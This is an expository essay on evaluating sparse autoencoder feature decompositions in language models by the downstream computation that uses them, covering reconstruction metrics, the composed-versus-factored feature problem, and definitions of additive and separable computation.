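# Judging feature decompositions by the computation that uses them

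## Features, sparse autoencoders and how they are usually scored

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Training produces this procedure by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the network does its task well, so nobody has written it down. Researchers therefore usually begin by breaking the network's internal state into smaller parts that they can study separately. A feature decomposition is a rule for doing this. It rewrites a vector of numbers inside the network as a combination of simpler pieces, in the hope that each piece corresponds to a *feature*, a variable the network represents, such as whether the text is in Arabic.

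We can split any vector in endlessly many ways, so we need to be able to tell a good split from a bad one. The usual test is whether the pieces add up to something close to the original vector. A more demanding test is whether we can also use the same pieces to describe the downstream computation, which is everything the network does with the vector afterwards.

### Activations and the residual stream

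Most of this work is on transformers, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. It looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that is often used in this literature, has 26 layers, and each activation passed from one layer to the next is a list of 2,304 numbers.

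*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a way that much later work relies on. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each layer computes an output from the activation and adds it back in, so the activation at any depth, called the residual stream, is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

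A later layer reads from the stream by linear projection. In the simplest case, it has a fixed weight vector $r$ and computes the dot product $r \cdot x$, which is large when the activation $x$ has a large component along $r$. Since $x$ is a sum, $r \cdot x$ is the sum of what the embedding and each earlier layer contributed along $r$. A normalisation step rescales the stream before each read, which complicates this a little. The layer then processes the results nonlinearly, so the joint effect of two contributions can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

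The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. If we rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the network would behave exactly the same.

### Why single neurons are poor units

Inside an MLP, individual coordinates do have some significance, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. This function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The coordinates are called neurons. Many of them respond to several unrelated things, which makes them less useful units to study than they first appear. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an analyst learns very little from knowing that it is active.

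One explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in very small networks. Each network squeezes a list of feature values $f$ into a shorter vector $h = Wf$, and then tries to recover the list as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. With three equally important and equally rare features and only two dimensions to put them in, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. The three feature directions are then 120 degrees apart, for instance $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction. Leaving out the bias $b$, the arithmetic goes like this:

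| Active features | Stored vector $h$ | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered perfectly, because the interference it causes in the other two is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, their vectors cancel and nothing is recovered. So the scheme works well only when features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive most of the time. It also mixes features within a coordinate. The first coordinate of $h$ rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3, so anyone studying it alone would find it responding to three unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues stress that it is very unclear how much of this geometry carries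 over to full-sized networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the feature directions outnumber the dimensions, an analyst has to find them from the activations somehow. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active parts out of a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as

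$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The first equation, the encoder, turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, most of whose entries are zero. The second, the decoder, multiplies each entry of $z$ by a fixed direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds the results to get the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. The entries, with their directions, are called *latents*. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use that word in *Gemma Scope 2* to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the features that the language model supposedly has. The distinction is important in what follows.

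Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sum of the latents' sizes multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes the SAE to use few latents. Neither term involves the rest of the model. Bricken and colleagues point out that their training does not use a latent's effect on the output, so they could use those effects afterwards as a check.

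A small example shows the trade-off between the two terms. The activation is $x = (3, 1)$, and the SAE has three latents with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The encoder uses the same directions with a bias of −0.5 on each, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero. The dot products are 3, 1 and −2.6. After the bias and the ReLU, $z = (2.5, 0.5, 0)$, so the decoder returns $(2.5, 0.5)$. The squared error is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ and the penalty is $3\lambda$. With a bias of −1 instead, only the first latent is active, and $z = (2, 0, 0)$. The decoder returns $(2, 0)$, so the error rises to 2 and the penalty falls to $2\lambda$. This second SAE has the lower loss when $\lambda$ is above 1.5, so the researcher's choice of $\lambda$ determines whether the SAE with the lower loss uses one latent or two for this activation.

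Both versions also undershoot, giving 2.5 or 2 where the true value is 3. Gao and colleagues say the penalty generally causes this kind of bias, and their TopK variant drops the penalty. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the others to zero. With $k = 2$, it would rebuild $(3, 1)$ exactly. Another popular variant, JumpReLU, keeps a latent's full value if it exceeds a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise.

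### The usual scores

Researchers normally report both how sparse an SAE is and how faithful it is, since either is easy to achieve alone. They measure sparsity with L0, the average number of latents active per input position. In the example, L0 is 2 for the first SAE and 1 for the second.

Raw reconstruction error depends on how large the activations are, so papers usually convert it into variance explained:

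$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}.$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation. An SAE that does no better scores 0, and one that reconstructs activations perfectly scores 1.

The other main score is how much worse the language model's predictions become when the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ replaces the original and the later layers run on it. Researchers measure this with the model's training loss, cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

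Neuronpedia's online scorecard *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* covers an SAE with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. On average, about 80 latents are active. The SAE explains only 0.75 of the variance, but replacing the activation with its reconstruction raises the loss only from 2.94 to 3.05. Setting the activation to zero would raise it to 12.44. Many papers, including *Aligned Training* (2026), use the zero-activation loss as a baseline and report the fraction of the loss recovered, which here is $(12.44 - 3.05)/(12.44 - 2.94)$, or 0.99.

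That 0.99 makes the SAE look better than it is, because the score is measured against a loss of 12.44. The model would get roughly that loss by guessing uniformly over its vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and almost anything would do better. Gao and colleagues raise the same problem with their own largest SAE, a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4. It recovers 98.2% of the loss by this measure, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

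Reconstructions with the same variance explained can also increase the loss by different amounts, because squared error weights every direction equally, while later layers depend on some directions and not others. Suppose a later layer uses only the second coordinate of $x = (3, 1)$. The reconstructions $(3, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$ have the same squared error, but the first removes all the information that layer uses, while the second leaves it intact. Something similar seems to happen in real models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and found that raising L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on variance explained but generally improved the loss. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream increased the loss more than those on attention or MLP outputs, at roughly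 the same variance explained.

### Ablation, patching and KL divergence

To learn what a single latent does, researchers change one thing inside the model and observe the output, because scores for a whole SAE do not show this.

Ablation means removing a component, usually by setting it to zero, and running the rest of the model as normal. Bricken and colleagues ablated a latent that is active on Arabic script. They ran the text through the model up to the MLP, subtracted the latent's contribution, and ran the rest of the model. Its predictions of Arabic characters got worse, which is evidence that the model was using the latent's direction to make them.

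Patching replaces a component's value with the value it has on a different input. For example, one might run a model on "The capital of France is" and replace the activation at one layer and position with the activation from the same sentence about Italy. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation carries information about the country that the later layers use.

Either way one needs a measure of how far the output has moved. The loss is a rather blunt one, since it depends only on the probability of the correct token. Say a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and after some change gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If the first token is the correct one, the loss is the same as before, although the model's view of the alternatives has reversed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence picks this up. For an original distribution $P$ and a changed one $Q$,

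$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

This divergence is the average log-probability that tokens lose, weighted by their original probabilities. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value. In the three-token case it is $0.3 \log 3 - 0.1 \log 3$, about 0.22 in natural logarithms. For the Gemma SAE above, Neuronpedia lists 0.10 with the rebuilt activation and 10.06 with the activation set to zero. Some researchers also train SAEs to keep this divergence small.

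### Equal scores, different parts

A worthless decomposition can score perfectly on all of these measures. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of which is active at a time. It can have a separate latent for every possible activation, which makes its dictionary just a list of those activations. Reconstruction is then exact and L0 is 1. The later layers receive the same input as they would without the SAE, so the loss increase and the KL divergence are both zero.

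Nobody trains an SAE like that, but milder versions of the problem occur. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. They trained four types of SAE on them, each with the right number of latents and the right target L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%.

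Researchers have no list of a real model's true features to check against, so they compare SAEs with each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that were trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and differed only in their random starting weights. Only 30% of latents had a close match in the other SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varies the amount of training data instead. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 29% of its latents passed a strict matching test. That share was still rising with more data, so some of the mismatch is probably due to unfinished training.

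The disagreement may also matter less than these percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that fail to reappear from run to run each contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. Together, these latents tend to cover the same low-dimensional regions in every run, but different runs divide those regions differently. This is reassuring for anyone who wants a good reconstruction, but less so for anyone who uses an SAE to identify individual features, because those features depend on how the regions are divided.

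Suppose two decompositions of the same activations have equal L0, variance explained and loss increase, but one has separate latents for "red" and "square" where the other has a single latent for "red square". An analyst using the first would conclude that later layers receive two facts and may combine them, while an analyst using the second would conclude that they receive one fact, already combined. Because the scores are equal, we can't use them to decide which analyst is right about what the network computes.

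## Why reconstruction cannot choose between decompositions

Lucius Bushnaq and Bilal Chughtai argue in Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) that ties like the one between "red square" and "red" plus "square" are part of a general problem. They claim that if we decompose one layer's activations without looking at the rest of the network, we will probably find features of the activations that need not be features of the model.

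Features of the activations are the variables that best explain the statistical pattern of the activation vectors at a layer. We could make this precise by choosing the decomposition that describes the vectors in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the variables that the network's computations use. To find them, we would draw the whole computation as a graph, with a node for each feature and an edge wherever one feature helps to compute another. We would then choose the decomposition with the simplest graph, meaning one with few edges and separate modules for separate jobs.

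### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Standard SAE training uses only the activations at one layer.
2. Those activations contain patterns from the data that the network never uses.
3. The activations do not determine how later layers use them.
4. So two networks can have the same activations at a layer and do different things with them. SAE training would give the same result for both, and that result may fit only one of them.

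Premise 1 follows from the loss function, which leaves out the rest of the model.

For premise 2, Bushnaq and Chughtai imagine a network that computes some function of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. In the data, every point $(x, y)$ happens to lie on a complicated curve. The network treats the two numbers as unrelated and doesn't use the curve. Anyone who studies its activations will still find the curve in them, and may well conclude that the network has learned it. Real data is full of regularities like this, and a network of limited size can't learn to use them all.

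Bushnaq and Chughtai's example for premise 3 is a layer of ten neurons that helps to compute $x^2$. Each neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(ax + b)$ with its own $a$ and $b$, and the output is $w \cdot h$, a weighted sum of the ten activations $h$. Only the component of $h$ along $w$ affects the output, but $w$ does not stand out in the activations, so an SAE would probably miss it. It is easy to find one step downstream, because the gradient of the output with respect to $h$ is exactly $w$. It would be much harder to find in a realistic layer. They describe 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 such functions, with ten neurons for each, so the groups overlap. An SAE might then find latents that roughly follow each function and look quite interpretable but don't match the directions that later layers use.

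I think the inference is hard to dispute, but it establishes only that a mismatch is possible. How often mismatches occur in real networks is an empirical question, and Bushnaq and Chughtai agreed with a commenter that their argument was not conclusive.

### Counting latents for red squares

When two dictionaries reconstruct equally well, sparsity favours the one with fewer active latents, as the colour and shape example shows. Suppose a network represents red as $(1,0,0,0)$, blue as $(0,1,0,0)$, square as $(0,0,1,0)$ and circle as $(0,0,0,1)$. A red square is then $(1,0,1,0)$. A factored dictionary has a latent for each colour and each shape, so it uses two active latents to rebuild this vector. A composed dictionary has a latent for each of the four combinations, so it uses only one.

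Both reconstructions are exact, so the loss increase and the KL divergence are zero for both. L0 is 2 for the factored dictionary and 1 for the composed one. The penalty on the latents' sizes is also lower for the composed dictionary. With directions of length 1, the factored latents have a total size of 2 and the composed latent has a size of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Adjusting $\lambda$ does not help, because the composed dictionary has the lower loss for any $\lambda$ above zero.

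Two networks can have these same activations but use them differently. In the first, one neuron responds to red things of any shape, another responds to squares of any colour, and the network uses the two for different purposes. The second has a single neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x \cdot (1,0,1,0) - 1)$, which is 1 for a red square and 0 for the other three objects. The factored dictionary suits the first network and the composed dictionary suits the second, but an SAE that minimises its loss will learn the composed dictionary for both.

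With more colours and shapes, the composed dictionary has to be larger:

| Values per factor | Composed latents | Active | Factored latents | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| $n$ | $n^2$ | 1 | $2n$ | 2 |

For ten colours and ten shapes, an SAE with 100 latents can still give every combination its own latent, but one with 20 latents can't, and the factored dictionary will reconstruct much better. So the researcher's choice of dictionary size can determine which decomposition is selected, still without considering how the later layers use the features.

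*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tests this in a variant of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, with data built from features that occur in combination. How common each combination is also matters, as *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* points out for an SAE with three latents and three true features. Suppose the features have perpendicular directions and size 1, and features 1 and 2 often occur together. The SAE could learn one latent per feature, or it could drop feature 3 and use the spare latent for the pair. With $\lambda = 0.1$, and ignoring shrinkage, a latent for the pair reduces the loss by $0.1 \times (2 - 1.41)$, or about 0.06, each time the pair occurs. Each time feature 3 occurs, a squared error of 1 replaces a penalty of 0.1, which increases the loss by 0.9. The latent for the pair therefore lowers the average loss if the pair is more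 than about 15 times as common as feature 3.

### When several features are active at once

SAEs do not always favour composed latents. Bushnaq and Chughtai give a counterexample with two groups of nine features, where an average of three are active in each group. The factored dictionary has 18 latents, of which six are active on average. The composed dictionary has 81, and by their count nine are active, one for each pair of active features from different groups. A well-tuned SAE should therefore learn the factored dictionary, because it needs fewer active latents.

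The count of nine is too high if we allow any set of latents that rebuilds the activation. Call the active features $a_1, a_2, a_3$ and $b_1, b_2, b_3$, all with strength 1. Then

$$(a_1 + b_1) + (a_2 + b_2) + (a_3 + b_3)$$

is the whole activation, and it uses only three composed latents. On this count the composed dictionary is still the sparser one, by three to six. If the strengths vary but have the same total in each group, five composed latents are always enough. If the totals differ, no set of composed latents rebuilds the activation exactly, because each one adds equal amounts to both groups.

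For an SAE, nine may be closer to the truth. The encoder takes one dot product per latent, and all nine pairs have the same dot product with this activation, so an encoder whose weights follow the latents' directions will switch on all nine or none. To pick three pairs that use each feature once, it would have to compare the latents with each other, which a single layer followed by a ReLU is badly suited to do.

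So the counterexample depends on details of the encoder and on how evenly the features are active. But the point Bushnaq and Chughtai drew from it still holds. Even where the factored dictionary is sparser, the network might be using the 81 combinations, and we could not tell from L0 whether it is.

### The network that draws animals

In a thought experiment from an online debate about SAEs, a network draws whatever animal the user asks for. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use those numbers to determine which shapes to draw, without any computation specific to giraffes, for example.

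If we train an SAE on the second half, using requests for many animals, it will probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger SAE might find "fat giraffe". These latents would be sparse and easy to interpret, because the data consists of animals like these. But we would learn little from them about how the network draws. If we set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the network would draw one even if its training data had none, and a dictionary of familiar animals gives us no reason to expect that.

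The main reply is that language models differ from this network, which does one thing on every input. A language model can do a huge number of tasks but does only a few on any given input. Each task might have its own compact code, like the fifty numbers. A single code for every task would need far more coordinates than the activation has, and most of them would go to combinations that make no sense, such as the height of an animal together with the mood of a Latin verb. So it makes sense for a language model to reuse its coordinates between tasks, and for us to look for a sparse decomposition.

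On this view, the sparsity penalty favours a latent for each animal, but the SAE's dictionary also has to cover every other task, so it may not have room for a thousand animal latents when fifty attribute latents would do. This is a good defence of sparsity across tasks, but a weaker one within a task, because a bigger dictionary could have room for a latent for each animal.

### Is the choice only one of convenience?

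One commenter on Bushnaq and Chughtai's post objected that the choice between "red square" and "red" doesn't matter much, because neither is in the network's own language, which we have to translate into ours. The commenter argued that "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, so tracing their effects on later layers teaches us the same thing as tracing the effects of "red".

This is correct for a neuron that reads only colour. Suppose the neuron takes the dot product with $(1,-1,0,0)$. The vectors for red, a red square and a red circle all give 1, so an analyst who had the composed latents could work out that shape made no difference.

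The reply from the post's side was that the same defence would work for raw neurons. Neurons represent the activation with no error, and every feature is some combination of them, so in principle we could recover every feature from them. Researchers use SAEs because that is too hard, and the purpose of a decomposition is to find the right combinations. With ten colours and ten shapes, a neuron that responds to red has one connection in the factored description and ten in the composed one, one for each shape.

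The choice between the two descriptions is more than a matter of convenience, because they can lead to different predictions. Suppose the data contains no green triangles. The composed dictionary then has no latent for them. The factored dictionary has latents for "green" and "triangle". An analyst who thinks the network uses these separately will expect it to handle a green triangle correctly, but that could turn out to be false.

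The same commenter thought that we could deal with unused patterns in the data by checking each latent's effect on the output, or by training for that effect, as end-to-end SAEs do. But both methods support the main point, that we need information from the later layers. Checking effects after training is also a fairly weak test. Adding the "red square" direction to an activation would change what both networks above do, so a visible effect does not show that we have the right unit. Transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, capture more of the computation, but Bushnaq and Chughtai accept that the basic version can still favor composed latents.

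There may also be no single dictionary that suits the whole network. Suppose a model represents a thousand animals as different mixtures of fifty attributes. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, while others read the size attribute, which the model also uses for houses. We can write the activation as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes. If we put both in one dictionary at full strength, the sum is twice the activation. Halving every latent fixes the sum, but then no latent has the value a circuit reads.

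### SAEs on untrained networks

Training an SAE on a network that has learned nothing can show how much of the SAE's success comes from the data. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of matching mean and variance. As a control, they took a trained model and gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so that the tokens no longer meant anything.

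They scored 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from passages in which it was active, then used the explanation to recognise further cases. The scores for trained and random networks were much closer to each other than to the control, and variance explained followed broadly the same pattern. The increase in loss was not useful for the comparison because a random network predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

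Part of the reason may be that a random layer can pass on sparse structure that was already in the text, which an SAE can then find. If the input to a layer is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse list $z$. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers with a ReLU can make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

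Latents from the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, such as "trainers" or "papers". In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these latents still had accurate explanations. One latent in the largest model responded to phrases about economic development.

Several people made this point in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the paper. They blamed the scoring method, because "this latent responds to the word *papers*" is about the easiest explanation for a language model to write or check. They also pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had trained an SAE on a random network in 2023. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and others made no sense to anyone. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text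 alone does. In the revised version of the paper, Heap and colleagues claim only that good average scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computation.

I think this is fairly strong support for premise 2 and weak evidence about how bad SAEs on trained models are. It isn't direct evidence for choosing between factored and composed latents, since a random network hasn't learned to use either.

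Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they either froze the encoder or decoder directions at random values, or required each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs came close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of whether single latents track known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). The 0.8 limit leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to be learned, so I would not call those directions random. This objection does not apply to the fully frozen directions.

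### Massive activations

In some language models, a few activation coordinates have enormous values, mostly at particular tokens. These massive activations can put nearly all of the variance along one direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models.

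When one direction holds nearly all the variance, variance explained is almost meaningless. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction holds about 99.89% of the variance, so an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly can miss a third of the rest and lose only about 0.04% of the total. The SAEs did roughly this, explaining 99.96% of the total variance but leaving 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

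Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, then looked for matches in SAEs trained from different random starts. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. One would expect the opposite, since the latents that matter most to the model ought to be the easiest to find again.

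A TopK SAE can reconstruct a single direction in many ways. Suppose the dominant direction is $(1, 0)$ and the activation is $(10, 0)$. The SAE can reconstruct it with one latent along $(1, 0)$ with value 10, or with two latents along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with value 8.33, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so it does not favor either solution when there are spare latents, and each run ends up with its own set.

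If we set one of the pair to zero, the reconstruction becomes $(5, -6.67)$, which adds a large sideways error. In the four models where Delisle and Tan tested this, removing only the sideways part of a top latent caused 88–100% of the damage. So the latent mattered mainly because it balanced other latents inside the SAE. Unlike reconstruction, ablation runs the later layers, but it can still measure a problem that the decomposition created.

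A penalty on the latents' sizes favours the single aligned latent, whose size is 10, over the pair, whose sizes add up to 16.7. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the usual scores, L0 and reconstruction error, changed by less than 1%.

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the top-50 share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The two Gemma models they tested had little of the problem to begin with. Across whole dictionaries, the share of latents that reappeared stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain only part of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found. A reproducible dictionary can also be wrong. SAEs that learned "red square" in every run would agree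 perfectly, even if the network used colour and shape separately.

### Independence in the data and separability in the computation

Colour and shape are independent in the data, since knowing an object's colour does not help us predict its shape. They are separable in the computation only if what the later layers do with colour does not depend on the shape. Either property can occur without the other, so independence does not show that colour and shape should be separate latents.

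Suppose half the objects in a dataset are red squares and the other half are blue circles. Colour and shape are then completely dependent statistically, but a network could detect them with separate neurons and use them for separate purposes. Now suppose all four combinations are equally common, and the network must output yes for red squares and blue circles and no for the other two. Colour and shape are now statistically independent, but the effect of each on the output depends on the other.

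Independence can still influence the representation a network learns. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested this with artificial data. They ran five hidden processes side by side, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. At every step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. Each of the $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ possible combinations had its own token, and nothing in the tokens showed that five processes were behind them. A small transformer learned to predict the next token.

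To predict well, the network must track what the tokens so far imply about the hidden states. For a process with three possible states, this means three probabilities, which two numbers can specify because the probabilities add up to 1. A factored representation tracks each of the five processes separately and needs $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions. A joint representation tracks every combination of states and needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$. When the processes are independent, the factored representation loses no information.

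The transformers learned the factored version. Covering 95% of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after, where the joint representation would have needed 135. The processes also had nearly perpendicular subspaces. The main experiments used a network only 120 dimensions wide, which could not have held the full joint representation, but networks 480 wide gave similar results. Results were also similar when each process depended on the ones before it, as long as the hidden states could still be tracked separately once the tokens were known.

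This gives some reason to expect factored representations in real networks, which makes an SAE's preference for composed latents more worrying. But it doesn't test the computation directly. Shai and colleagues measured how many dimensions the activations filled and whether they could recover each process from the activations, and neither measurement shows how later layers use the five parts. The parts are also two-dimensional and vary continuously, so a dictionary of sparse single directions would fit them poorly even if it separated the processes.

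They then made the factored representation worse at prediction. With some probability, they replaced the token with a random one, which the network can't distinguish from a genuine one. A genuine token carries information about all five processes and a random one carries information about none, so the right beliefs about the processes become linked, and tracking them separately loses information.

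The networks still went to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps at every noise level tested. With little noise they stayed there, but with more noise they gradually spread into further dimensions and recovered the missing information. Someone who examined one of these networks early in training would have found five neatly separated parts, even though the network could have predicted better by tracking how they were linked.

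## What it means for a computation to factorize over features

So far, we have called colour and shape separable when the later layers use colour in the same way whatever the shape. A network that detects red squares fails this strict condition, even if it stores colour and shape in separate places and combines them in one simple step. Researchers who say a computation factorizes over features may mean this condition or one of three others, and the same features can meet one and fail another.

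### Additive effects

Let $f$ be a single number that the network computes downstream, such as a neuron's value or a token's score. It is additive in two features $a$ and $b$ if

$$f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b)$$

for some functions $g$ and $h$. Changing $a$ then moves $f$ by the same amount whatever $b$ is. Suppose a neuron computes $2r + 3s$, where $r$ is 1 for red objects and $s$ is 1 for squares. Red adds 2 whether or not the object is square, so an analyst who has measured the two effects separately can predict the joint effect by adding them.

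For smooth functions there is an equivalent condition on the mixed second derivative:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial a\,\partial b} = 0 \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } b.$$

If this holds, the slope of $f$ in $a$ is the same at every $b$, and moving $a$ away from 0 therefore changes $f$ by the same amount at every $b$. So $f(a,b) = f(a,0) + f(0,b) - f(0,0)$, which is a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$.

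On/off features have no slopes, but the same reasoning leads to the mixed difference,

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0),$$

which is zero exactly when $f$ is additive. Medical statisticians use this formula to ask whether two treatments interact. In *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, the four terms are the response rates of patients who received both treatments, only one of them, or neither. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, apply it to SAE latents and build a measure on it, the SAE Additivity Residual.

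| Function | Neither | Red only | Square only | Both | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2r + 3s$ | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| red AND square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| red OR square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| exactly one of them (XOR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The derivative version can mislead in a network with ReLUs, because a ReLU is piecewise linear. The neuron $\text{ReLU}(r + s - 1)$ computes AND, and its mixed difference is 1. But its second derivatives are zero everywhere except along the line $r + s = 1$, where it has a kink. An analyst who computed second derivatives at typical inputs would wrongly conclude that the neuron was additive.

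With more than two features, the mixed difference for one pair can depend on the other features. Let $t$ be 1 for large objects and 0 for small ones, and let $f = rs(2t - 1)$. The mixed difference for red and square is 1 for large objects and −1 for small ones. If half the objects are large, it averages to zero, although red and square interact in every case. Pairwise tests that average over the other variables therefore don't detect this interaction. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), the source of a standard interaction test in statistics, has a separate test for three-way interactions.

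### Additive between groups

Some variables interact strongly with each other but not with anything else. It then makes sense to put them in one group and ask for additivity only between groups. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, write this as

$$f(z) = \sum_{B} f^{(B)}(z_B),$$

where $z$ is the full list of variables and $z_B$ is the part of it in group $B$. For smooth functions, this is equivalent to a zero mixed second derivative for every pair of variables from different groups.

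Their example is an image of two balls. Each ball is one feature, made up of a horizontal and a vertical position. A pixel lights up only if both of a ball's coordinates are right, so the coordinates of one ball interact. But the whole image is the sum of one image per ball, so the two balls have additive effects. The effects stop being additive when one ball passes in front of the other, because the front ball hides pixels the other would have lit.

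How strict the condition is depends on how the variables are grouped. If every variable has its own group, the condition is ordinary additivity, and if all the variables share one group, every function satisfies it. So we learn little from a claim that a network is additive between groups until we know how large the groups are and how the analyst chose them. Shai and colleagues' transformers tracked five hidden processes, with two numbers for each. Each pair of numbers would be a natural group, since the experimenters knew the processes in advance.

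### Sparse dependence

A different aim is for each later variable to read only a few earlier ones:

$$y_j = f_j(x_{S_j}), \quad \text{with } S_j \text{ a small set.}$$

If two later neurons compute $y_1 = r$ and $y_2 = s$, each depends on one feature. Describing the same activations with $u = (r+s)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (r-s)/\sqrt2$ instead gives $y_1 = (u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $y_2 = (u-v)/\sqrt2$, so each neuron depends on both $u$ and $v$. The computation is additive in both descriptions but sparse only in the first.

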